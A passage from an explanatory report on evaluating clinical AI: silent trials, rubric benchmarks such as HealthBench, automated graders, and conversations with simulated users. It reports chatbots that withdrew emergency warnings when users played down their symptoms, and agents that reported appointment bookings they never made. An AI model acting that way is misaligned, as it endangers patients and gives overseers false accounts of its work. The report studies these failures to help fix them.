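Before the trial, the team should lock the model and its threshold, and set the trial's length or the number of cases it needs. Besides accuracy, the team can measure how often inputs are missing, how long an answer takes and how many alerts staff would receive, according to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that a model predicting length of stay ran silently for six months on 1,052 admissions at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London. The researchers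 tallied its results each month.

Dutta and colleagues ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern US, from March to August 2024. The model scored adult patients every 15 minutes across 198,494 hospital visits. It had an AUROC of 0.89 for Sepsis-3, close to the figures from the hospitals where staff could see the alerts.

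That average overstates how well the model would work for a doctor on the wards. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, most of whom were easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. The overall AUROC also varied with the definition of sepsis and was 0.94 and 0.85 under two other standard definitions. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms for Sepsis-3, the model would have flagged a fifth of all visits, and about one alarm in nine would have been correct. Half of the correct alarms came less than 3.4 hours before the official onset, which may be too late to help the clinicians in the survey.

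The paper is inconsistent about predictions made before clinicians acted. The researchers write in the discussion that accuracy did not fall significantly, which fits the results for cultures and antibiotics under Sepsis-3. But when they counted only predictions from before the first lactate order, the AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75. Another measure, which tends to rise when a condition is more common, went up. This suggests the restriction also changed the mix of patients, so the drop is hard to interpret.

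### A fault that only live data revealed

In a project at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, Kwong and colleagues built a model that reads ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys and predicts which of them will need surgery. Its AUROC on held-back data was 0.90. In a silent trial at the same hospital from August to December 2020, the model flagged every kidney and its AUROC was 0.50.

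The team first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the original data and more often had the problem on the right side. Adjusting for age and side hardly helped. The main cause was the image file format, which further testing on the original archive could not have revealed. The original scans were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new ones as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.85.

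By then the team had used the trial's data to fix the model, so it needed new patients for a fair test. It ran a second silent trial with 202 children, in which the model had an AUROC of 0.91, a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 54%. These figures measure how well the model predicts surgeons' decisions, which also depend on the surgeons' habits and on what families want.

Silent trials take months and need a working connection to the hospital's systems. Kwong and colleagues add that a hospital needs enough patients, people who understand AI, and a clinician who can secure funding. In the US, an ethics board usually has to review the study and decide whether the tool counts as a medical device, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*.

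### When to stop, and what reviewers have found

Neither Kwong and colleagues nor Dutta and colleagues mentions a rule for stopping early in their methods. This is less serious than it would be in a drug trial, because hidden output can't mislead anyone, but some rules would help. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends suspending a tool already in use when it lacks required inputs or its performance leaves preset limits. A team could pause a silent trial for the same reasons and restart the count after the repair. The team shouldn't stop early just because the results look good, since that could make a lucky run the final result.

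The protocol also has to say who may look at the output while patients are still in hospital. If a researcher sees a high score for a patient whom nobody is treating, saying nothing could harm the patient, but alerting clinicians would mean the trial was no longer silent for that case. The simplest solution is for nobody to look until the patient has gone home, although technical staff still need some way to notice a broken data feed.

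Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review, led by the university's researchers, that found no formal guidelines for silent trials and huge variation in their methods. Some trials used measures with little clinical meaning, and others reported the bare minimum. The same group is now writing guidance. Melissa McCradden, who co-leads the group and also worked on the Toronto trial, wants silent trials to become mandatory.

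In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of clinical AI after development. Only 18 studies qualified, and few of them were silent trials. Good results on past records often failed to hold up in later tests. Most of the studies came from rich countries, and many were in radiology, so a hospital in a poorer country has little evidence to guide it in testing a risk score.

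### What hidden output cannot show

A silent trial can show that an alarm would have sounded three hours before a patient's sepsis was formally diagnosed, but not whether a nurse would have noticed the alarm, believed it after eight false ones, and called a doctor who then chose the right treatment. It also can't show whether staff would have become less watchful of patients who set off no alarm. Two hospitals could get identical results in silent trials and very different results in use because one has a nurse who checks every alert and the other sends alerts to a crowded inbox. Measuring these effects requires a study in which staff see the tool's output.

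A tool's accuracy becomes harder to measure once clinicians act on its warnings. If a doctor acts on a correct warning and prevents the illness, the record shows a warning but no illness, which looks like a false alarm. El Arab and colleagues cite work showing that a successful model can seem to get worse for this reason. A hospital that skips the silent trial may never be able to measure the tool's accuracy without this distortion.

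## Scoring open-ended answers with benchmarks, rubrics and automated graders

A hospital can check a sepsis score against what later happened to the patient, but no record contains the right reply to a text like "bad headache since lunch and my eyes have gone funny". To count a generative tool's errors, evaluators first have to decide what a good reply would contain, and then a person or a program has to read every reply.

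### Exam questions

Early evaluators mostly avoided scoring open-ended answers by giving language models the exams that doctors take. A *benchmark* is a standard set of test items that anyone can run on any model, and the best-known medical ones, such as MedQA, consist of multiple-choice questions. Because the questions come with an answer key, a computer can mark thousands of replies in minutes, with no disputes over the marks. A model that does badly lacks knowledge that almost any medical tool would need, and its developer learns this at very little cost.

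Good results are less informative because nearly all recent models get them. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* quotes Ethan Goh, who runs a Stanford group that evaluates health AI, saying that models score close to 100% on the older exams. In 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes a question-answering tool for doctors, announced a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam, according to Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering*.

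Unlike a multiple-choice exam question, a real user leaves out relevant facts and doesn't provide a list of answers that includes the right one. Checking only the chosen answer also misses cases where a model picks correctly for a bad reason. *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (2025) noted that most benchmarks still used exam formats, and added written clinical cases and simulated patients to its own multiple-choice questions.

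The format can also make a tool look worse than it is. In the test of ChatGPT Health described in the first section, the tool recommended less urgent care than was needed in 52% of emergencies. According to Kucharski, OpenAI replied that the researchers had made the tool choose one option after a single message, and that the failures came from only two clinical scenarios, one of which accounted for about 85% of them. When OpenAI reran the cases and let the tool answer freely, it asked for more information in over 80% of the worrying cases. OpenAI was defending its own product, and asking a good question doesn't guarantee good advice. But a group at Macquarie University also concluded that the 52% depended heavily on the format.

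### Marking against a rubric

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test free-text answers in 5,000 conversations, some generated by software and some written by people trying to make models fail. The company worked with 262 physicians, who between them have practised in 60 countries, to write a rubric for each conversation. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. The conversations cover seven themes, including emergencies, uncertainty and global health. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* lists five categories of criteria: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, understanding of context, and following instructions.

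Each criterion carries points, which are negative for harmful content. An automated grader, originally OpenAI's GPT-4.1, checks whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is the reply's total points divided by the maximum possible.

Suppose a woman who is 34 weeks pregnant texts the maternity assistant about a bad headache and blurred vision, and doctors have written four criteria for the reply:

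| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to go to hospital now | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Is short and plain enough to follow | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gives the clinic's number | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Suggests taking a painkiller first and waiting | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| Total | 20 available | 7 | 10 |

Reply A scores 7 out of 20, or 35%. The penalty lowers its total but does not change the 20-point maximum. Reply B tells her to phone the clinic in the morning and scores 50%, so the reply that misses the emergency gets the higher score. Raising the first criterion to 30 points would reverse the order, but reply A would then score 68% despite advising her to wait.

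When rubric scores are added together, points for including a phone number can offset points lost for missing an emergency. The maternity team should therefore keep a separate pass mark for the hospital instruction, as its first criterion already does, and use rubric totals for qualities that can reasonably offset each other, such as brevity and detail.

The same thing happens when a benchmark averages thousands of conversations. HealthBench has a subset called Consensus, which uses only criteria that at least two physicians validated. In 2025 OpenAI published overall and Consensus scores for several models, and OpenAI also gave their error rates on the urgent cases in Consensus:

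| Model | HealthBench score | Consensus score | Errors in urgent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 67.2% | 95.7% | 0.4% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 92.8% | 3.4% |
| o4-mini | 50.1% | 91.8% | 11.2% |
| o1 | 41.8% | 91.5% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 88.7% | 20.6% |

o1 scored only 1.3 points below o3 on Consensus but made more than five times as many errors in urgent cases. These models are old, but when choosing between two current ones for a triage tool, it still makes sense to check the figures on urgent cases before the total score.

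### Checking the grader

Doctors would need months to check 5,000 replies against 48,562 criteria, and they would have to start again for each new model. An automated grader makes the task affordable. In *MedGemma on HealthBench*, Luginbuhl used a laptop to run a small Google model on all 5,000 conversations and paid $39.21 for the grading.

To validate its grader, OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's judgements with those of physicians. The Decoder reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agree with each other. That is a modest standard, because Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues say that two physicians' ratings of the same item commonly differ by 30–40% or more. They also note that doctors disagreed over pneumonia and breast biopsies long before they began rating AI.

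A grader can also agree with clinicians most of the time and still be useless. For example, the maternity team's second criterion limits how often the text around "go to hospital now" suggests that the user can wait. If clinicians read 400 replies with this advice and found that suggestion in 20, a grader that never reported it would agree with them 95% of the time.

The team should measure the grader's own sensitivity and specificity instead. If the grader catches 16 of the 20 faulty replies and wrongly flags 19 of the other 380, it has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It will report 35 faults in 400 replies, or 8.75%, when the true figure is 5%. An assistant that meets a limit of 6% would then fail because of its grader. The team can correct for this:

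true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate) = (0.0875 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.05.

The correction works only if the grader makes errors at the same rate on new replies as on the ones the clinicians read. If the team changes the assistant's style, or the grader's supplier updates the model, the clinicians have to read another sample. Twenty faulty replies are too few to estimate the grader's sensitivity precisely, so the team would want to collect more, perhaps by writing some deliberately.

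### The worst of several tries

An average over many runs can hide an occasional terrible answer. OpenAI also uses worst-case measures for health, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Universal Medical Intelligence*. One way is to run each conversation several times, keep only the lowest score, and average those scores across the test.

Suppose a tool's reply to a certain message scores 90% nine times out of ten and 20% the tenth time. Its average is 83%. In eight independent tries, the chance of at least one bad reply is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%, so the expected worst score is

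0.57 × 20% + 0.43 × 90% ≈ 50%.

The worst score falls as the number of tries rises, so two tools can be compared only if both had the same number of tries. For a triage tool, the worst score is more relevant than the average because a user in an emergency gets only one reply. It also heavily penalizes a tool whose replies vary only in tone, which is another reason to apply it to the critical criterion instead of the whole rubric.

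### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI released a second benchmark alongside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free version of its chatbot for verified health professionals in the US. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review for clinicians, reports that the company chose 525 tasks from 15,079 candidates. For each task, one physician held the conversation, wrote the rubric and rated the reply. A second checked the work, and a final reviewer settled disagreements. Each rubric criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points.

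The tasks cover three uses. About half are consultations, such as working through possible diagnoses or choosing a treatment. Another 27% involve writing and documentation, and 15% involve medical research. (The review's breakdown leaves 9% unexplained.)

OpenAI made the test hard on purpose. In about a third of the tasks, physicians were trying to expose weaknesses, and difficult conversations appear about 3.5 times as often as they did among the candidates. For comparison, physicians in the relevant specialty wrote their own answers with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the main results:

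| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

Before launch, physicians tried the same product on 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated the replies safe and accurate in 99.6% of them, or all but about 28. The benchmark score of 59.0 is not the percentage of answers that were right. It can be lower than the physicians' figure because the benchmark concentrates on hard cases and deducts points for omissions that a busy doctor might not notice or mind.

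The physicians' score is odd, though. Specialists with unlimited time earned less than half of the available points on criteria that other physicians had written. Perhaps they missed a lot of important things. Or perhaps the rubrics ask for more than a good answer needs, and language models are better at supplying everything a rubric might contain. The results for each use, which OpenMFM reports, give some support to the second explanation:

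| Use | ChatGPT for Clinicians | GPT-5.4 alone | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 51.0 | about 51 | 42.7 |
| Writing and documentation | 64.1 | 34.6 | 32.1 |
| Medical research | 67.0 | 58.1 | 56.3 |

The physicians did worst at writing and documentation, which they do every day. It is hard to believe that their colleagues would judge specialists' notes and letters to be only half as good as a chatbot's. In consultations, where a mistake is most likely to hurt someone, the product led by eight points. On difficult tasks from physicians' ordinary use, the product and the physicians were statistically tied.

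The table also shows why the FDA wants developers to test the finished device. The clinicians' version uses GPT-5.4, but scores nearly 30 points higher than GPT-5.4 alone on writing and no higher on consultations. A buyer who saw only the model's scores would have greatly underestimated how well the product writes.

OpenAI has since tested GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it gave to all free users in May 2026. The model scored 38.4 on HealthBench Professional, according to the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). OpenAI notes that this is 5.5 points higher than GPT-5.3 Instant, its previous free model. It is only 0.8 points higher than the older GPT-5.1 Instant, because scores fell between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3.

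OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), published six weeks later, describes GPT-5.5 Instant's performance as similar to that of the company's frontier models on "an aggregate of health evaluations". This is hard to reconcile with its score on this benchmark, which is ten points below GPT-5.4's, unless it did much better on the rest of the aggregate. The post also reports that a panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above physicians' answers, although the model's benchmark score is below the physicians' 43.7. The panel judged a different set of conversations, and it compared answers with each other instead of checking them against criteria. A developer with several such results can choose which one to emphasize.

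### Google's three methods

Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, whose framework starts from critical user journeys, propose to combine three methods so that each covers for the others' faults.

| Method | What the tool has to do | Who marks it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed questions | Choose from fixed answers | The answer key | Unrealistic, and the questions may be in the training data |
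| Automated graders | Answer open questions or hold a conversation | Another language model, using a rubric | The grader has biases of its own |
| Expert review | The same, plus resist attempts to make it misbehave | Clinicians and other experts | Slow and expensive, and experts disagree |

Developers would use all three methods while building the underlying model and turning it into a product, and again after release. Each method would measure three domains. *Accuracy* covers false statements and departures from medical consensus. *Safety* covers harm that could follow if someone acted on the answer. *Usefulness* covers whether the person can understand the answer and act on it. An accurate answer can still be dangerous, for example if it helps someone harm themselves, and an answer that is both accurate and safe can be useless to a patient who can't follow it.

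The most valuable part of the framework is that it scores each domain separately. The framework's paper cites a review of more than 760 evaluations of language models in medicine, which found far more attention to accuracy than to safety or usefulness. *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) reports that Google's personal health agent did better than the company's Gemini model on personal health tasks, but 17% of the agent's summaries had safety gaps. A single combined score would have shown only the improvement over Gemini.

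The framework also separates two kinds of omission. Leaving out a potentially fatal drug interaction counts against safety, while leaving out helpful background counts against usefulness. HealthBench accounts for this difference through points, which is how reply B scored higher than reply A.

The paper rejects universal pass marks and proposes that clinicians and developers agree on the marks and the rubric's weights for each product, according to its clinical risk. This makes sense, because a sleep-tips app and a tool that drafts discharge summaries shouldn't face the same limit on errors. But the paper contains no worked example of a pass mark, so a developer is left with blanks much like the maternity team's and is also in charge of filling them in.

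One proposal would save experts' time by having several automated checks clear low-risk answers and pass doubtful ones to clinicians. An error that passes every check would not reach a clinician, so clinicians should also read a random sample of the cleared answers.

The paper cites Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) as an example of testing a model before anyone builds a product on it. The report's health tests cover consumers' questions, local and visual information, asking for missing details, and high-risk situations. These tests evaluate the underlying model, so a company that built a maternity assistant on Gemini 4 would still have to test the assistant.

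### Developers who set, sit and mark the exam

OpenAI wrote both HealthBench tests, and in the second, GPT-5.4 graded its own answers. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues prefer a grader from a different family of models, because graders can favour answers like their own. In the Indian Samiksha study, however, the one grader that scored its own answers did not favour them.

The overlap also seems to include the physicians. OpenAI says that more than 260 physicians in 60 countries review its models' answers, and that it uses their feedback both to shape ChatGPT's responses and to write rubrics. These figures nearly match HealthBench's, so the two groups are probably much the same. A model that has learned from these physicians' feedback will do well on a test built from their rubrics, even if it has never seen the questions. That is fine if the physicians are right about what makes a good answer,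 but the model and the test will share any blind spots the physicians have.

Researchers outside an AI company can still depend on its products when they evaluate its models. *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* by Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues, compared general models such as GPT-5 with OpenEvidence and another specialist tool for doctors. The first version of the study used MedQA and HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the only grader for HealthBench, and GPT-5 scored highest. According to the study's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected that the same company had made the benchmark, the grader and the highest-scoring model.

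The researchers replaced the grader with a panel of three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which decided by majority vote. They also collected 100 real questions that clinicians had asked a chatbot at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. Twelve physicians scored the systems' answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written each one. The general models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62, while the two specialist tools averaged 3.17 and 3.24. All 12 physicians ranked the general models higher.

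The original ranking held, at least for these systems. The reviewer still thought that the physicians' scores should be the main evidence and HealthBench a supplement, which seems right. Even the new test is slightly biased toward GPT, because the clinicians had put their questions to a version of GPT and may have asked the kind of question it answers well. The physicians also judged whether answers were good for clinicians, so the result is weak evidence about tools for patients.

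### Questions that the model has already seen

A model trained on the test questions can score well through memorization. MedQA and HealthBench are both public, and companies train models on large amounts of text from the internet. Kucharski reports that after Vishwanath's study appeared, OpenEvidence complained that general models had already been trained on the benchmark questions and answers. The same concern applies to the perfect score on the licensing exam that OpenEvidence had announced earlier.

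Even a small leak of test questions matters when models have similar scores. If a model would get 70% of new questions right but has memorised a fifth of the test, it will score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%. Publishing the rubrics makes the problem worse, because developers can then see exactly what earns points. But nobody can find a bad criterion in a rubric they can't read. Justin Norden, who runs Qualified Health, told Fierce Healthcare that he welcomed HealthBench partly because others can verify it. A reasonable compromise is to publish some of the cases with their rubrics, keep the rest for the final test, and replace any case that has been used.

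### Long answers and familiar styles

A longer answer has more chances to meet a rubric's criteria. OpenAI acknowledges that developers could use length to raise scores without making answers any better, and now adjusts for it. On HealthBench Professional, a reply of 2,000 characters keeps its score, and every further 500 characters cost 1.47 points. GPT-5.5 Instant's replies averaged 2,775 characters, so its score fell from 40.7 to 38.4:

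40.7 − (775 / 500) × 1.47 ≈ 38.4.

The adjustment reduced its lead over GPT-5.3 Instant, which gives shorter answers, from 6.9 points to 5.5. The penalty on the original HealthBench is about twice as large, at 2.99 points.

OpenAI worked out these penalties by running several of its own models at different levels of wordiness, so they may not suit other companies' models. The penalty for an extra 500 characters is the same whether they contain a vital warning or polite filler. For a text-message assistant, a hard limit on length would be simpler, since someone with blurred vision is unlikely to want to read 2,000 characters.

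Answers can also gain or lose points for style. OpenEvidence objected that one of its answers scored 20% worse for lacking a particular email header. That penalty might be fair if the user had asked for an email, but it doesn't measure whether the medical content was correct.

Using a different grader can also change scores. Luginbuhl reports that the small Google model scored 45.1%, ahead of o1's 41.8%, but he used GPT-4.1 mini as the grader, while OpenAI had used the full GPT-4.1 for its published results. The standard error of half a point reflects chance variation in the conversations and doesn't account for one grader scoring slightly higher than another. A three-point gap between models scored by different graders is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

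### Physicians' criteria and patients' priorities

Physicians chose HealthBench's criteria and the points for each. They are the right people to judge whether a headache in late pregnancy is an emergency, but they have no special authority on how much detail a frightened person wants or whether she would trust the reply.

The weight given to each rubric criterion can determine which tool scores higher. Suppose two replies both tell the user to go to hospital, which is worth 10 points. The first also gives a full explanation, while the second uses plain words. If physicians assign 5 points to each of these qualities, the replies tie at 15 out of 20. If patients assign 2 points to the explanation and 10 to plain words, the first reply scores 12 out of 22 (55%) and the second scores 20 out of 22 (91%).

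When physicians decide how answers are scored, the scores reflect physicians' preferences rather than patients'. Asking more physicians or improving the grader doesn't fix this, since even a grader that agrees perfectly with physicians reproduces their preferences. Patients could instead set the weights for usefulness, while clinicians keep control of accuracy and safety.

### When a high score supports a purpose

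A benchmark score is stronger evidence that a tool serves its stated purpose when the test closely resembles the intended use. HealthBench Professional is decent evidence that ChatGPT for Clinicians can help a doctor draft a document or find research, because physicians based the tasks on that kind of work and tested the product itself. It is weaker evidence of how the tool would perform in any particular hospital. OpenMFM notes that the benchmark leaves out work inside electronic record systems and local constraints, such as which drugs a hospital stocks, and advises institutions to run their own tests before deployment.

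A high HealthBench score would be a reason to choose one underlying model over another for the maternity assistant, especially if the model made few errors in urgent cases. It could not show that the assistant meets any of its criteria, so the team needs its own test cases in English and Spanish. The team can have clinicians write the safety criteria and recent mothers write the clarity criteria, then use a grader from a company other than the one that supplies the assistant's model. Clinicians should read every emergency reply that the grader passes, because a mistaken pass would let a dangerous assistant through. With 630 emergencies in each language, that is at most 1,260 replies per run, which a few clinicians could read in a week or two.

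Most of these replies would still answer a single, complete message. Users text in fragments, forget to mention symptoms such as blurred vision, and reply "ok thanks" when they have not understood.

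## Testing conversations with simulated and real users

Evaluators have to test whole conversations to find out whether a tool asks about blurred vision when a user mentions only a headache, and whether it keeps to its advice when the user replies that the symptom is probably nothing. They also need to see whether a chat about swollen feet drifts into advice on tablets by the eighth message. A clinician who reads one reply to one complete message can judge whether the advice is right, but can't check for these problems.

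Test cases written by doctors hide these problems because they already contain the important facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the "preformulation gap". Ready-made cases skip the first stage of a real consultation, in which somebody finds out what is worrying the patient and turns the story into something that can guide the next step. The paper instead looks at whether a model asks the key questions first, corrects a patient's unsafe plan, chooses a sensible level of urgency when facts are missing, and leaves notes that a clinician can use.

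Evaluations need to check more than how many facts a tool collects. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six clinicians with GPT-4o as interviewers of simulated psychiatric patients. GPT-4o recovered 88% of the facts planted in the patients' histories, compared with 39% for the clinicians. But it more often drew conclusions about topics that had never come up (57% against 28%), and it less often explored a safety concern such as thoughts of self-harm (33% against 67%). The clinicians had 20 minutes for an interview that routinely takes over an hour at their hospital, so their 39% probably understates what they normally learn.

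### Three chatbots and users who play down their symptoms

The cheapest way to get many conversations is to have a language model play the user. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, October 2026) describes doing this with three WhatsApp chatbots. One helps South African teachers and parents recognise hearing loss in children, one coaches Kenyan women on diabetes and diet, and one decides who in India can safely join an eight-week breathing rehabilitation programme. UserTrace, the company behind the method, worked with the organisations that run the chatbots.

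Each simulated user combines a persona, which covers lasting traits, with a scenario, which is the user's reason for writing that day. One persona is a Kenyan woman who can't afford the brown rice and oats the chatbot keeps recommending, writes short messages in a mixture of Swahili and English, and is likely to give up if the next answer ignores her budget. Her scenario might be a baby that has been moving less. Local experts checked the scenarios. They also compared the personas with samples of real conversations and asked for changes until they found the personas representative.

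The model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the user's messages, revealing symptoms gradually over up to ten turns, and then scored each conversation against criteria that local experts had defined. The researchers had to write resistance into the scenarios because language models tend to play unrealistically agreeable users.

The team ran every chatbot on two underlying models, Google's medical model MedGemma and either ChatGPT or Claude. Testing took three rounds in South Africa, four in Kenya and two in India, and covered nearly 6,000 conversation turns. Clinicians reviewed the failures, and the developers repaired the chatbots between rounds.

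The chatbots' main failure was to withdraw a correct emergency warning when the user played down the symptoms without adding medical information. One user was 32 weeks pregnant and had noticed less movement from the baby. After the warning, she wrote that she had felt a couple of small movements and that babies sleep a lot, and the chatbot agreed that this "can be normal". Another chatbot agreed that a child with an ear infection, a bad headache and sensitivity to light could wait until morning, although these can be signs of meningitis.

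These conversations would have passed a test that scored only the first reply. User ratings probably wouldn't reveal the problem either. Mittal and colleagues cite research in which people rated agreeable answers as better and more trustworthy.

| Measure | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya: warning kept when the user plays symptoms down | 2 of 9 scenarios | All scenarios |
| India: unsafe enrolments | 4 of 18 | 0 of 14 |
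| India: people classified correctly | 86% | 92% |
| Kenya: stays within scope (ChatGPT / MedGemma) | 40% / 53% | 95% / 98% |
| South Africa: stays within scope (ChatGPT / MedGemma) | 84% / 74% | 100% / 97% |

After the repairs, a Kenyan user with bleeding at 18 weeks of pregnancy gave six reasons for staying at home: it was a tiny amount, it had nearly stopped, she might waste the hospital's time, she had no pain, her partner was at work, and she had read online that spotting was common. Each time, the chatbot told her that she needed to be seen in person.

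### What the repairs involved

Firmer instructions to the model fixed only some of the failures, because others came from the software around it. In Kenya, that software closed the conversation whenever a user sent "thanks", even if a warning was still unresolved. In another case, the software sent a user back to the main menu after she was referred to a clinician, so her next message, about voices telling her to harm her baby, reached neither the chatbot nor a person. In a transcript, such faults look like bad judgement by the model, so testers also need a log of what the software did.

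The chatbots almost certainly improved, but it is hard to know by how much. The developers added scenarios where they had found failures, so the first and last rounds were not the same test. A fault in the first three Kenyan rounds also carried information from one scenario into the next, and the chatbot once addressed a farmer as a new mother. That fault may partly explain the score of 2 out of 9. Even a score of 9 out of 9 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 28%.

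One repair was only partial. The South African chatbot refused seven times to agree that the child with suspected meningitis could wait, but it never recommended anything more urgent than going to a clinic or pharmacy soon. Experts can also disagree about such answers. When the Kenyan chatbot referred a case of vaginal bleeding to a clinician instead of treating it as an emergency, the evaluators considered the answer one level of urgency too low, while the clinical lead called it a miss.

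The maternity team can turn this failure into a criterion that once the assistant has said "go to hospital now", it must keep that instruction through six attempts by the user to play the symptoms down. A single attempt would be much too easy a test. If the assistant gives way 5% of the time at each attempt, independently, it will give way at least once in 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, of conversations. The team also needs cases in which the assistant should change its advice, such as when the user realises that the blood came from a cut on her hand. Otherwise an assistant that ignored everything after the first message would pass.

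### Two benchmarks for comparing models

SIM-UT is for repairing a particular chatbot. *PatientAgentBench*, by Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues at Amazon (2026), compares how well different models work as the basis for agents that book appointments, request prescriptions and contact doctors. VERA-MH, from the mental health company Spring Health, has the much narrower purpose of testing how safely chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version.

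| | SIM-UT | PatientAgentBench | VERA-MH |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it tests | The finished chatbot, through its WhatsApp number | A model inside a standard agent with 15 tools | The text of a chatbot's replies |
| Simulated users | Local personas based on real conversations | 1,200 invented patients with health records | 100 personas, reflecting mainly US users |
| Longest conversation | 10 turns | 15 turns | 30 turns |
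| Scoring | Criteria specific to each chatbot | The same 102 criteria for every conversation | Up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no |

All ten models in PatientAgentBench did what the patient asked in at least 93% of conversations. Their pass rates on triage varied far more, from 32% to 88%. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed nearly every task but passed on triage in only 36% of conversations. Agents often dealt with an administrative request without asking about the symptoms behind it. An agent that does this can still pass on task completion by booking the right slot for someone who should be in an emergency department. The weakest models also reported bookings they hadn't made, which the graders could catch because they saw the record of each action as well as the conversation.

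These pass rates are, if anything, too high. A pass requires 3 points out of 5, and a conversation that gives the agent little to triage gets 4 by default. The two models used as graders, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also came first and second in the ranking. Clinicians checked 75 conversations, and their average scores were within one point of the graders' in 79–93% of cases, depending on the dimension. But by that measure, scores of 2 and 3 count as agreement, even though 2 is a fail and 3 is a pass.

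VERA-MH began with ten personas. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) reported that the automated grader was more lenient than clinicians and gave the same rating as they did only 41% to 60% of the time. The current version rates whether the chatbot notices signs of risk, asks about them, guides the user to human help, is supportive, and respects the limits of AI. For each of these dimensions, the grader answers a series of narrow questions, starting with the most dangerous faults. The first "yes" to a fault settles the rating, so a developer can see what went wrong. Testing one chatbot costs about $220.

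In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using the original ten personas. About 24% of the clinicians' ratings were "high potential for harm" and 31% were "best practice". The most common fault was failing to ask whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was in danger. In half of the conversations, according to the automated grader, the chatbot never properly established this. The grader generally agreed with the clinicians, but different versions of it missed between 15% and 23% of the clinicians' ratings of potential harm.

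A test of how a tool responds to suicidal users needs to include users who are explicit about their intentions as well as users who are vague. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that the tool showed crisis messages more often when users described no specific method of suicide than when they described one.

VERA-MH doesn't assess pop-ups or transfers to human staff, so a product with good safeguards outside the chat could do better in use than in the test. A product could also do worse in use, since VERA-MH wouldn't detect a fault like the one that returned the Kenyan user to the main menu.

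### Patient actors and usability sessions

Medical schools test how students talk with patients through objective structured clinical examinations. Students move from room to room, and in each they meet an actor trained to play a patient with a fixed history. An examiner scores them against a checklist. A chatbot can take the same examination if the actors communicate with it by typing. Google tested its diagnostic chatbot AMIE this way, and Vatanparvar and colleagues note that it matched or exceeded primary care physicians' diagnostic accuracy in some simulated consultations.

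Actors can hesitate, misread a question or become irritated, which a language model rarely does unprompted. Actors are also expensive, their performances vary, and those available locally may not resemble the tool's users. Shi and colleagues cite a 1987 study in which physicians interviewing such actors drew out only about 55% of the information that experts considered important. A pass mark of 100% would therefore be far stricter than ordinary practice, and having some clinicians interview the same actors would provide a useful comparison.

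Another limitation of actors is that they have studied the part. An actor playing a pregnant woman with a headache knows that her blurred vision matters, but a real patient at home may not connect the two symptoms.

In usability testing, people from the group the tool is for try to complete a realistic task while an observer notes where they get stuck. Afterwards, they explain what they understood. For the maternity assistant, the most useful question is "What would you do now?" If the assistant has just told a participant to go to hospital and she answers that she would see how she feels in the morning, the assistant has failed, even if a clinician thinks its reply was good.

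Small groups are enough to find common problems. With 15 participants, the chance that at least one of them hits a problem is about 96% if it affects one user in five, but only 54% if it affects one in twenty. Shi and colleagues found a basic flaw in their own test this way. They had planned three eight-minute interviews per clinician, but people in pilot sessions ran out of time or gave up, so they switched to one 20-minute interview. But 15 people are far too few to show that 85% of users would follow an instruction.

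### The Oxford study of the public using chatbots

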